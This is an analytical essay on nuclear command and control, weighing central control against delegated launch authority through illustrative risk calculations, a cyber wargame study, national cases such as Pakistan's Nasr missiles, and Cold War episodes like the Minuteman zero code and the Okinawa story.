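How strongly central control invites an attack on the leadership depends on the country. Leaders have successors, so an attack has to succeed before a successor takes over. Delegation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it or suspects it. Eisenhower kept his instructions delegating authority secret, so they could make retaliation after an attack more likely but could hardly deter Soviet leaders who had never heard of them.

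### An illustrative calculation

Assume that anyone with authority to use nuclear weapons has a 0.1 per cent chance of misusing it in a given year, and an even chance of surviving a surprise attack. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. If *n* people hold the authority and their fates are independent, then

chance of at least one misuse in ten years = 1 − 0.999^(10*n*)

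chance that an attack eliminates all of them = 0.5^*n*

| People with authority | Misuse within ten years | All lost in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 3 | 3% | 12.5% |
| 7 | 7% | 0.8% |
| 70 | 50% | Practically zero |

Each extra commander halves the chance that none survives, so the first few account for most of the reduction. Going from seven commanders to seventy lowers that risk by less than one percentage point but raises the risk of misuse by more than forty points. On these numbers, a government might reasonably delegate to a few senior officers but would have very little reason to let them pass the authority further down.

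The same figures show when an enemy would be tempted. Take an enemy that cares only about not being hit. If it strikes a country with a lone leader, it has a 50 per cent chance of being hit in return, so striking first makes sense only if it thinks the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to attack anyway. Against three commanders the threshold is 87.5 per cent, and against seven it is over 99 per cent. So even a lone leader is not much of a temptation in quiet times. The danger comes in a crisis, when a government already half expects war. (The real thresholds would be lower, because a damaged force does less harm when it retaliates.)

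Requiring a second person's consent would greatly reduce the risk of misuse if the two people went wrong independently. Both members of a pair would then go wrong in the same year about once in a million years, and the ten-year risk from seven pairs would fall from 7 per cent to 0.007 per cent. The real reduction is almost certainly smaller, because the two officers see the same reports and the junior one may defer to the senior. If the second officer goes along with a bad decision half the time, the risk falls only to 3.4 per cent.

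Requiring two people to consent also makes retaliation less certain. If there are seven pairs, and each person has an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving an attack, there is a 13 per cent chance that no pair survives intact. Putting both members of each pair in the same bunker, where they live or die together, brings that chance back below 1 per cent, but makes them more likely to make the same mistake.

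American missile squadrons have a partial solution. Normally, two of a squadron's five crews have to turn their keys to launch its fifty missiles. But *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014) explains that a single crew's vote will also launch all fifty after a delay of at least thirty minutes, unless another surviving crew vetoes it. The last surviving crew can therefore still carry out a valid order, and the veto lets other crews stop one crew from launching on its own.

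The commanders' chances of survival may not be independent either. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a single event, such as the collapse of the communications network, prevents all seven commanders from ordering retaliation. Retaliation would then fail in about 11 per cent of attacks, and appointing more commanders would barely help. Misuse could also cluster, for example if a false report reached every commander at the same moment. A decade with no misuse would then be more likely than the table suggests, but several commanders might act together when misuse did occur. Most of the risk would also fall in a few days of crisis, which a yearly average does not show.

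### How fragile Cold War command was

In the later Cold War, American planners worried about communications at least as much as about the president's survival. Bracken (2020), in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, writes that by the 1980s the communications system, not the weapons, was clearly the weakest part of American nuclear forces. Many of Strategic Air Command's studies and war games opened with a Soviet strike on Washington and high-altitude nuclear explosions over Nebraska, whose electromagnetic pulse would knock out power and telephones. The attacker would aim to make the United States hit back with a damaged and badly coordinated force.

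To address this problem, which more missiles would not have solved, the government spent heavily on protecting the network and on clearer rules for who would take charge. According to Bracken, those rules covered pre-delegation, the line of succession, and how to find out who was still alive.

Blair's *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) went further, arguing that the weakness of the command system ruled out effective retaliation and invited a Soviet first strike. A report he wrote for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment apparently reached a similar conclusion, which appalled the Pentagon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panic at the Pentagon*.

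Blair returned to the subject in 2014, in a review of a history of nuclear accidents by the journalist Eric Schlosser. Schlosser had obtained several declassified studies of decapitation, all of which found that a few Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. Missiles from Soviet submarines near the coast could have hit Washington before anyone told the president they were coming.

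The United States responded by authorizing nuclear use in advance and planning to launch on warning. Soviet leaders would not delegate, so they dug deep bunkers, built Perimeter and copied the American policy of launching on warning. In Blair's account, planners on both sides doubted that any of these measures would work, and so came to prefer striking first, while their leaders, communications and forces were intact.

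If Blair is right, central control creates a danger that the five steps leave out, because a government that fears losing its leader may fire first. But his claim is about what planners preferred, and no American or Soviet leader acted on that preference in any crisis, including the Cuban missile crisis.

Others thought decapitation was impossible. *NC3 is there a ghost in the machine* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2018) summarises a study that counted 2,307 American command and communications targets and 1,580 targets among the strategic forces. The Soviet Union could have aimed two warheads at each, nearly 7,800 in all. But before the warheads landed, American crews would have launched missiles, got bombers into the air and alerted the submarines. The study concluded that surviving "self-directed elements" would retaliate massively, even if late.

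The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Blair doubted that the United States could retaliate effectively, and the study concluded only that the survivors would eventually retaliate heavily. It also assumed that they would act without central direction. It therefore supports spreading out the ability to fire, and gives little reassurance to a state whose crews cannot fire without the leader.

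Nobody has tested a command system in a nuclear war, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave some idea of how one might perform. Bracken points out that the hijackers chose their targets as symbols of American power and had no plan to disrupt communications, yet the president was in the air and out of contact with the Pentagon. The plan to protect senior leaders failed because officials either didn't know it or declined to follow it. The president's aircraft was due to refuel at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where crews were loading live nuclear weapons onto B-52s for an exercise. When Vladimir Putin asked for reassurance about the higher American alert level, the White House couldn't reach the president to answer.

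Bracken concludes that realistic practice matters more than better equipment. The episode also shows that an attacker can cut off a leader by accident. Bracken therefore wants governments to distinguish deliberate from incidental damage to an enemy's communications, as they do with harm to civilians. But the victim might not see the difference, and a government that had lost contact with its forces would wonder whether a nuclear strike was next.

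Computer networks have added another way to attack central control. According to Blair, a secret Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found that hackers could take over the main radio transmitter that sends launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately obey an unexpected order. Air Force missile crews did not get the same change, because their missiles might be destroyed if they delayed during a surprise attack.

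### A wargame about a vulnerable command network

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a wargame to study how people would react if a cyber attack threatened their nuclear command network. The 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six, and each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took over a border region. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

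The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the enemy had the same weapon, and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness it targeted. Some were in both situations, and the rest were in neither.

| Condition | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
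|---|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon, own network safe | 41% | 21% |
| Had the cyber weapon, own network vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| No cyber weapon, own network vulnerable | 28% | 0% |
| No cyber weapon, own network safe | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, the teams with a vulnerable network and no cyber weapon were the least likely to go on alert. Nearly half of their players said the weakness had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, and some doubted that their weapons would work at all. These results are some evidence against the claim that a government with a fragile command system will fire first out of fear.

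The game gives more support to the idea that a fragile command network attracts attack. In the second scenario, among teams that had the cyber weapon, 82 per cent of those with a safe network used it, compared with 92 per cent of those with a vulnerable one. About 30 per cent of the teams without such a weapon still wrote one into their plans. Of the 43 teams that described a campaign against the enemy's nuclear forces, 39 planned to attack the command network as part of it.

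Many vulnerable teams turned to delegation or automation. One planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate for a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and to tell the enemy so. Another would announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch if the country suffered a nuclear attack or if "we lose the war". A third wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its forces. These teams understood that delegation has to be public to deter anyone. But some of their conditions were very loose, since a commander might mistake a software fault for an attack on the network.

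Schneider and colleagues quote these plans but don't count them, so the game can't show how much more often vulnerable teams delegated than others did. Each condition had fewer than thirty teams on average, so the difference between 21 and 11 per cent is only a few teams. Only 16 per cent of the players had nuclear expertise, and the teams had no live opponent. The researchers also deliberately made the cyber weapon far more effective than a real one would probably be. The attack in the game would have cut leaders off without killing them, so it tested only half of the decapitation argument.

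### France, China and India

Other nuclear states have chosen different points between central control and delegation. Much of what outsiders believe about them is inference.

| | Who decides | Weapons in peacetime | Locks | When crews can probably fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | The president | Submarines ready at sea | American advice in the 1970s, details secret | In peacetime |
| China | The chair of the Central Military Commission | Warheads traditionally stored apart from missiles | Little known | Only with the launch order |
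| India | A council chaired by the prime minister | Low readiness on land | Little known | Late on land, earlier at sea |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | Reportedly in parts at several sites | Reportedly its own | Early in a war |

Narang thinks France, like Britain, probably gives its crews the ability to fire in peacetime because it is confident in its procedures and people. France keeps a missile submarine at sea, so an attack on Paris couldn't destroy all its forces. The president can keep the right to decide because a successor would still have the weapons.

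China, by contrast, kept most of its warheads in a central depot that served smaller storage sites, according to Narang's 2019 account. The chair of the Central Military Commission had to approve every step towards higher readiness. Missile units would probably be given the ability to fire only when they received the order to launch. They reportedly practised fitting warheads to missiles in the conditions they would face after a nuclear attack.

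Central control makes the leadership an obvious target. China accepted the risk that its forces might fail to respond, partly because no neighbour threatened to overrun it with conventional forces, and partly, Narang suggests, because the Communist Party wanted tight control over the army. China had also promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its retaliation needed to be reasonably certain but not fast.

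That account may be out of date. China has since built several hundred missile silos, which are much less useful if the warheads are stored elsewhere. Its submarines raise the same difficulty, because they would probably leave port with warheads on their missiles. Narang expected China to keep these rather noisy boats in port until late in a war.

India began with a system like China's, but Narang thought it was becoming less clear whether it still had one. If India wanted to be able to destroy Pakistan's long-range weapons before Pakistan could fire them, it would have to ready its own weapons earlier. Indian leaders might keep control of land-based missiles until the last moment but give submarine crews the ability to fire as soon as they sailed.

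### Pakistan's short-range weapons

The problem is hardest for Pakistan, because it threatens to use nuclear weapons first against a stronger conventional army. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* that the country has about 170 warheads. One of its missiles, the Nasr, has a range of only 70 kilometres and seems intended solely to stop invading Indian troops. General Khalid Kidwai, who used to run the nuclear programme, said that Pakistan had expected India to send in eight or nine brigades within two to four days.

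Pakistan keeps tight control of its warheads in peacetime. A former head of the country's missile development complex said in 2013 that each warhead was kept in three or four parts, each at a different location, and that technicians would assemble it "only at the eleventh hour". According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Pakistan's Nuclear Arsenal is Becoming More Vulnerable*, separate storage and staff screening withstood the violence of 2007 to 2009, but the system is now under more pressure and has less outside help.

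Pakistan couldn't keep its Nasr missiles unassembled during an invasion. Their launchers have to be within 70 kilometres of their targets, so they might be overrun within hours. They might lose contact with headquarters even sooner, and a former commander of India's nuclear forces has suggested that India would try to cut the link. If Pakistan waited too long to assemble the weapons, it might lose them, and India would have less reason to take the threat seriously.

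Analysts disagree about what would happen next. Formally, a battery would still need a direct order from the National Command Authority, the body of senior politicians and officers that decides on nuclear use. Its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, controls the movement of all nuclear forces. Narang doubts that this central control would do much to restrain troops at the front, where there might be few physical barriers to stop them from firing the assembled missiles. Feroz Khan, a retired brigadier who worked for the Strategic Plans Division, has suggested that the batteries must be able to fire if communications fail. In that case, Narang writes, Pakistan might have ten red lines, "one for every Brigadier that has a Nasr battery under his command".

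Narang is describing brigadiers' ability to fire, which he infers from what a believable threat would require. He doesn't cite any order that gives them release authority, and he allows that Pakistan might hold the batteries in secure places until well into a war. Brigadiers would probably gain the ability early, but it is much less certain that they would have permission. Even so, a brigadier who had lost contact with headquarters as Indian tanks approached might fire without permission. Ten brigadiers would put Pakistan close to the table's row for seven people, but a yearly misuse rate of 0.1 per cent doesn't apply to officers who would hold the weapons only in the worst week of a war.

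Since late 2025 Pakistan has concentrated control at the top of the army. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) created a commander of the National Strategic Command. The prime minister appoints the commander from among the army's generals on the army chief's recommendation, and no court may question the choice. The commander oversees the nuclear command and reports through the army's chain of command, according to *Pakistan Army*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). The army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, also gained full command over the Strategic Plans Division, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025).

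The first commander took office in July 2026 (The Express Tribune, *General Syed Aamer Raza assumes office as the first Commander*, 2026). The next month, the National Assembly amended the law on the National Command Authority while the opposition boycotted the vote (The Express Tribune, *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act*, 2026). In 2025, before these changes, Kristensen and colleagues described the prime minister as the authority's chair.

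A single army chain of command may reduce confusion about whose orders count, but it also gives an enemy fewer headquarters to destroy. In the short war of May 2025, Indian missiles damaged several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, where the army has its headquarters. Officers there could not easily have known whether India was attacking an airfield or starting to attack the command system. The prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the National Command Authority, though the defence minister played it down and then said it had never happened.

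Pakistan may be finding a way to delegate less authority over its nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026) argues that since that war the country has put more emphasis on conventional forces, including a new Army Rocket Force Command. If conventional rockets could stop an invasion, Pakistan would have less reason to send nuclear weapons to the front.

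### What makes delegation less necessary

Keeping weapons ready to fire pushes a state towards delegation, as with the Nasr, and so does spreading them among many units. Headquarters then needs a working link to every unit, and any unit whose link fails is useless unless it can act alone. Narang mentions rumours that North Korea once relied for these links on its mobile phone network, which an enemy would probably jam at the start of a crisis.

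Submarines reduce the need to delegate authority, as they do for Britain and France, because the decision to retaliate can wait until it is clear who is in charge. But unless they carry coded locks, as American submarines do, they also give more people the ability to fire.

Better communications help without giving anyone else the ability to fire. During the Cold War, the president's airborne command post would probably have taken off at the first warning and met the president's helicopter somewhere outside Washington. Blair's *Strategic command and control* set a more ambitious long-term goal of a system that could delay retaliation by at least 24 hours. A president who could safely wait a day would not need to launch on warning, and commanders would need advance authority much less. Such a network is expensive, and Narang doubts that most states with small arsenals can afford one.

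### What evidence would settle the question

Researchers could start by counting, in the written plans from the wargame that Schneider and colleagues have already run, whether teams with vulnerable networks delegated more often than the others. A new game could put players on the attacking side and vary what they know about the enemy. If players were much less willing to attack the leadership of a state that had announced delegation, that would support step four of the argument. If they attacked just as often, delegation would add risk for little benefit.

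A later war game series that Schneider lists in *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* tests different warning networks and cyber weaknesses inside nuclear platforms. It may help explain when leaders trust their own systems, a question researchers still dispute. The roundtable *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* describes current thinking about cyber threats to nuclear forces as full of contradictory assumptions.

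Soviet war plans would be better evidence than any game. They might show whether planners believed an attack on Washington would prevent retaliation, and whether they suspected that American generals could retaliate without a presidential order. If that suspicion led them to give up on decapitation, delegation worked even though it was secret. But Eisenhower and his successors accepted the risk of delegation for very little benefit if Soviet planners never thought decapitation would succeed.

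Governments also have exercise records that show how often units lose contact with headquarters and for how long. A state has a weak case for delegating to anyone if its units nearly always regain contact within hours and its submarines are hard to find. The case is much stronger if units often lose contact for days, provided commanders can be trusted to respect the limits on their authority.

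## How far control has slipped below the top

Six Cold War cases give some idea of how well limits on nuclear authority held in practice. The evidence ranges from signed presidential orders to one man's memory of one side of a telephone call. In the best-documented case, presidents knowingly gave up a safeguard in small steps. In the others, people lower in the chain of command may have had more permission or ability to fire than their leaders intended, or may have received a launch order that no leader had given.

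### From civilian to military custody

Under a 1946 law, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held the bombs, and in 1948 Truman refused to change that. By 1959 the armed forces held two-thirds of a much larger stockpile.

| Year | Weapons held by the AEC | Weapons held by the military | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1948 | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 0% |
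| 1950 | 298 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1952 | 823 | 9 | 1% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The Pentagon's own account is *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). Censors blacked out most of its figures for each agency, but Wellerstein (2018), in *OASOD, "History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons"*, points out that the government released them in another study, Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*. Those figures add up to the totals in the official history. In 1961 Belk, a White House aide, passed on a paper that put the commission's remaining share below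 10 per cent (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*).

*The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes many small decisions that each gave the military a little more control over nuclear weapons. No president ever decided to end civilian custody. The design of early bombs made this gradual transfer easy because their nuclear cores were separate, so Truman could send the other parts abroad and keep the cores at home. By the end of July 1950, 89 sets of these parts were in Britain. They were useless in an emergency without cores, and in June 1953 Eisenhower let the military have an equal number of cores.

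In August 1955 Eisenhower set a new rule that the AEC would keep custody of every weapon with a yield above 600 kilotons, about 40 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, even at military bases. The AEC and the Defense Department then agreed on exceptions. Airmen could hold the weapons during maintenance and readiness exercises, carry them in tactical aircraft, and load them into bombers when their own commander decided there was an emergency. Under the agreement, these exceptions did "not constitute a transfer of custody". Nobody could insert a core unless the AEC custodian approved and was present.

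The military soon found the custodians a nuisance. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defence, proposed that military officers act as the commission's agents, arguing that they would obey its restrictions as well as civilians did. The commission accepted this for ships and transport in June 1956, and Eisenhower extended it to all dispersed high-yield weapons in February 1957. Military officers could now hold the job of guarding these weapons against premature military use. Two years later Eisenhower gave the military custody of all the dispersed weapons.

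Emergency arrangements changed in a similar way. In a practice alert in June 1955, officials took too long to authorise the handover of bombs and notify the people holding them. The Department of Defense (1956) reported the problem to Eisenhower and assured him that a transfer did not imply authority to use the weapons. In April 1956 he approved an automatic procedure. If one of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency, the AEC's custodians would hand over every finished weapon without waiting for the president. A revision in 1960 required an order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone above them, but by then few weapons remained to transfer.

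This case is well documented, and the records show that Eisenhower personally reviewed and signed each authorisation to disperse weapons, but his subordinates sometimes interpreted his orders broadly. In December 1954 he wrote that he would direct the number of weapons to be transferred "in separate actions from time to time", but Wilson told the Joint Chiefs that only transfers beyond the current schedule would need further presidential approval. The Pentagon's historians noticed the difference and found no sign that anyone had objected.

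Release authority formally stayed with the president, apart from the advance permissions Eisenhower gave. But civilian custody, the only physical barrier to unauthorised use, had largely ended before the first coded locks arrived in 1962. In the interval, the president depended mostly on the discipline of the officers who held the weapons.

Nobody restored civilian custody. In February 1961 the commission told Kennedy it would delay Eisenhower's last dispersal order so that the new president could review it. In May Kennedy let most of the order go ahead but held back additional weapons for allied forces.

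### Allied aircraft on alert

The clearest breach of a limit came in Europe. In 1958 defence officials assured Congress that the nuclear parts of weapons would stay separate from the aircraft or missiles that would carry them. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander, an American general, decided to put allied strike forces on alert with complete American weapons aboard. The alert began in July and required two aircraft in each chosen squadron to be ready within 15 minutes.

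The Pentagon let several such arrangements go ahead on the authority of the Joint Chiefs or the supreme commander, without the secretary of defence's specific approval. It also did not tell the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about them, although the law required it to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Officials argued that the United States still had custody as long as an ally would need "an act of force" to get a weapon without permission. According to the Pentagon's own history, American custody of some missiles "hung by the thin thread" of a single key.

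This case is more troubling than the bookkeeping between two American agencies, because a general's alert order changed who could physically use a weapon, and the lawmakers responsible for the rule learned of it late. The committee's tour of European bases led Kennedy to correct the problem by requiring locks on the weapons.

### Admiral Felt's commanders

According to the National Security Archive, by the end of 1958 Eisenhower did not want his advance permission to use nuclear weapons extended to lower-level commanders without specific presidential approval.

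Before he leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, Daniel Ellsberg was a researcher for Admiral Harry Felt, the head of Pacific Command. In an interview reproduced in *Ellsberg: U.S. Military Planned First Strike on Every City in Russia* (2017), Ellsberg said he had known in 1961 that Felt had passed his authority to use nuclear weapons to the Seventh Fleet and various commanders, who had passed it down again. Communications failed for part of every day, which gave them a practical reason to delegate.

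Ellsberg said that in 1960 a major at Kunsan in South Korea had 12 aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and "felt he could order these planes into action" against targets in Russia and China (*Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, newspaper report, November 1977).

Felt may have believed the rules allowed him to delegate to the Seventh Fleet, because the original 1957 authorisation had allowed delegation to the commanders of numbered fleets. Nothing in the released texts would have allowed delegation to a major at an air base. Eisenhower had expected only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, so the major had either heard of a permission he was not supposed to know about or worked out for himself what he could do.

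The only evidence is Ellsberg's testimony, and in the major's case Ellsberg was reporting what the major believed. No released order from Felt's headquarters confirms Ellsberg's account. But he was right about the larger secret when he said publicly in 1977 that Eisenhower had delegated authority to commanders and that Kennedy and Johnson had renewed it. The earliest published reference to this that Burr knows of dates from the early 1980s, and the government did not release the 1957 authorisation until 1998 or Eisenhower's general instructions to commanders until 2001. Being right about the delegation makes Ellsberg's claim about Felt believable, but doesn't prove it.

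If Ellsberg was right about communications, one of Eisenhower's main safeguards was weak in the Pacific. An officer was supposed to act alone only when he couldn't reach the president. If a base lost contact for two hours a day, to use an invented figure, one false alarm in twelve would arrive while it was out of contact, and the safeguard wouldn't stop the officer from acting on it.

It isn't clear what corrected this, or when. Ellsberg's own answer was that "communications got better, but the delegations never changed".

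### Soviet forces in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sent nuclear weapons to Cuba under General Issa Pliyev. The larger missiles could reach American cities. Pliyev also had tactical weapons for use against an invasion: bombs, cruise missiles and short-range Luna rockets.

On 8 September staff officers in Moscow prepared an order that would have let Pliyev use tactical nuclear weapons against an American landing if he lost contact with Moscow and had no other way to hold out. Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, did not sign it. At a 1992 conference in Havana, however, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the operation, said that Soviet commanders had been given this authority. According to the National Security Archive, Gribkov and other Soviet participants maintained that Malinovsky had given it orally before the commanders left for Cuba.

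As the crisis began, Soviet leaders discussed allowing Pliyev to use tactical weapons against an airborne assault while keeping the strategic missiles under their own control. Malinovsky advised waiting, because such an order might give the Americans grounds to use nuclear weapons. On 27 October, Malinovsky's *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962) "categorically" confirmed that Pliyev, code-named PAVLOV, could not use nuclear weapons from missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas or aircraft without orders from Moscow.

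The written evidence strongly supports the ban but gives little support to the oral permission, which rests on thirty-year-old memories. The unsigned draft fits either account, because Malinovsky may have rejected the idea or may have preferred to leave no record. Either way, Pliyev clearly had no permission by the most dangerous day of the crisis.

His forces could still have fired their tactical weapons. The National Security Archive believes that the larger missiles needed codes from Moscow but that the tactical weapons did not. Apart from storing the warheads separately, Moscow relied on its troops to obey the ban. The 98 tactical weapons stayed in Cuba for more than three weeks after the ban. They left only after 20 November, when Malinovsky ordered the 6 bombs, 12 Luna warheads and 80 cruise missile warheads home on the steamship *Atkarsk*.

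The telegram of 27 October did not mention torpedoes. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba with nuclear weapons, and that day American warships were trying to force one of them, B-59, to the surface. In the popular version, told in *The man who saved the world* (2022), an officer named Vasili Arkhipov single-handedly prevented a world war by using the last veto to stop the boat from firing its nuclear torpedo.

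Vadim Orlov, a signals officer on board, said the captain, exhausted and out of contact with Moscow, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, but calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and another officer and decided to surface. Some Soviet submariners have doubted that the captain ever gave the order. Accounts also disagree about whether a captain needed Moscow's permission and whose consent he needed on board.

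It is uncertain whether B-59 came within one vote of firing or whether its angry captain briefly made a threat he would not have carried out. In every version, the crew had a nuclear weapon, had lost contact with its government and might have thought a war had started. The crisis passed when the submarine surfaced, and higher authority played no part in ending it.

### Eight zeros

In 1963 the American government ordered a coded lock for the Minuteman missile. The lock was supposed to stop crews from launching without a code from outside their underground launch centre.

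Bruce Blair said that the code meant to prevent unauthorized Minuteman launches did not do so until 1977. According to the National Park Service, he served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, partly as a Minuteman launch officer. He recalled that the code was 00000000, that every crew knew it, and that their checklist included making sure the panel still showed zeros. The military denied this to Congress. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes its reply that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

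Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. Under the technical manual in force in 1973, crews normally kept the eight code switches "set at 00000000". They turned another switch to unlock the missiles, and the launch checklist had no step for entering a code. The 1978 manual added that step. Blair also quoted Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which records a decision to remove the unlocking code from the launch centres and so end their "independent launch capability".

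Both sides could be right. The 1973 manual describes the switch as making a "secure code" available to the next panel, so the zeros may have been only the resting position of the dials, with the real code stored in the equipment. In that case the denial was accurate about the digits but did not address the larger problem. The code was already in the room, and crews needed nothing from their superiors to unlock the missiles. The best evidence for this is the command's own history, which supports Blair.

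A lone officer still couldn't have launched, because the two-person rule applied and the system normally required a second crew's vote. But for up to 14 years, the lock added almost nothing to those procedures.

The correction followed from an effort to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted to employ fewer crews and have each on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer sleep while the other stayed awake. That weakened the two-person rule, and the command took the code out of the launch centres to compensate. Blair added that crews had been sleeping on duty for years anyway. Today the National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the codes, according to the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*.

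### The Okinawa story

The most alarming case is also the least well supported. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Okinawa missiles of October* (2015), by Aaron Tovish, gives the account of John Bordne, an airman on the Japanese island of Okinawa in 1962. Bordne said that soon after midnight on 28 October, launch crews received an order to fire 32 nuclear missiles. He said the senior officer on the shift, Captain William Bassett, doubted the order and held the crews back until a superior cancelled it.

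A lieutenant leading another crew reportedly refused to accept that Bassett could overrule the order and told his men to go ahead. *The Okinawa missiles of October*, published on Behind the Black, quotes a warning that Bordne knew of this only because he heard one side of a telephone call.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Tovish relied on a three-hour interview, a chapter of Bordne's unpublished memoir and more than 50 emails. This was a serious effort to understand one witness, but it did not independently confirm his account, and the article included the words "if borne out as true". *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* also relies on veterans' testimony.

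Mindling (2025) is sceptical of Bordne's story, which he heard in 2006 or 2007 while writing a history of these missiles. He had served with the same type, the Mace, in Germany. He insists on hard evidence rather than the word of one or two witnesses. That standard seems right here, because an order to eight crews should have left traces in logs and message records.

If the story is true, a false order came down through the proper channel, and a captain stopped it by questioning it when he was supposed to obey. The lieutenant would have been the one following procedure. This failure differs from the other cases because nobody on Okinawa had taken authority that belonged to the president. The story is too uncertain to show how often this happens.

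### How control slips

Most of these changes began with a sensible request for readiness. In 1955 the Joint Chiefs pointed out that commanders planned to use most of their nuclear weapons in the first few days of a war, so the weapons had to be close by. Spreading them out would also make them harder for an enemy to destroy. Both arguments were sound, but neither implied a limit on how many weapons the military needed. In hearings in 1956 and 1957, a general said the Army alone needed 151,000.

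Unreliable communications also weakened central control, because an order that forbids action without permission is hardest to enforce when commanders cannot reach their forces. Felt's officers and the crew of B-59 both had to consider what they would do if they heard nothing from their superiors, and Moscow's draft order for Pliyev dealt with the same problem.

Exceptions then became routine. The commission's 1955 agreement allowed airmen to hold the largest weapons only in particular situations, such as loading, maintenance and transport, but these made up much of a bomber base's work. The sleeping missile crews had no permission at all, and their superiors stopped noticing. Such habits can last. Blair cited a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Most may have been minor, and many were mechanical, but some were deliberate violations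 of safety rules.

Secrecy kept these changes from people who might have objected. Officials had good reasons to hide the details from the Soviet Union, but they also hid them from allies and Congress. Wainstein notes that when Truman approved storing bomb parts in French Morocco in 1952, the French were not to be told. Even within the government, the papers for Eisenhower's dispersal orders left out the numbers of weapons, which an aide kept on a separate sheet. Few people could have seen where the yearly steps were leading.

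Compliance in form only was the hardest slippage to detect, because an inspector with a checklist would have found everything in order, including the AEC's custodians and the Minuteman's code panel. In September 1962 the Joint Chiefs briefed the White House on nuclear weapons in Europe. In the script, *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas*, which Lemnitzer (1962) sent to McGeorge Bundy, they promised that no American weapon could be used there until the president approved, and they credited carefully planned "administrative and physical safeguards". The secretary of defence was then still considering the schedule for installing the locks, and some commanders had advance permission to fire.

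### What pulled authority back

Outside inspection worked best when inspectors could look for themselves. The Joint Committee had its own staff, a legal right to information and members willing to visit the bases. The committee complained in its report that the Pentagon failed to comply with the law when it supplied facts only on request. Without the tour, the committee might have gone on believing the assurances of 1958.

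Presidential review did not always end commanders' existing permission to use nuclear weapons. In April 1961 Kennedy approved a new policy for NATO after a review recommended that local commanders be told not to use nuclear weapons, even in self-defence, without explicit authority from the president or someone acting for him. The Joint Chiefs replied that the existing strategy was already flexible enough. Despite Kennedy's clear preference, commanders kept their permission to answer a major conventional attack with nuclear weapons until Johnson changed the instructions in 1968.

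Better communications reduced the need to give local commanders permission in advance. In 1962 the Pentagon began a survey of the links between European headquarters and every nuclear weapon site. It also told the American command in Europe to send simulated release messages at random, without warning, and to report what needed fixing. These tests measured whether a real order would arrive, which helped show whether local commanders needed advance permission.

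Physical changes lasted longest. Once the *Atkarsk* had taken the warheads away, Pliyev's officers couldn't use them, whatever Malinovsky had told them in private. A lock can do much the same, but only if somebody checks that the people it is meant to restrain don't already have the code, as the Minuteman case shows.

### Good control or good luck

No nuclear weapon is known to have been used without a leader's authority. The bombing of Nagasaki comes closest to an exception, because it went ahead under a standing order that Truman may never have seen.

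A perfect record proves less than it seems to. Suppose the chance of unauthorised use somewhere in the world had been 1 per cent in every year since 1945. The chance of getting through 81 years without one would be

0.99^81 ≈ 44%.

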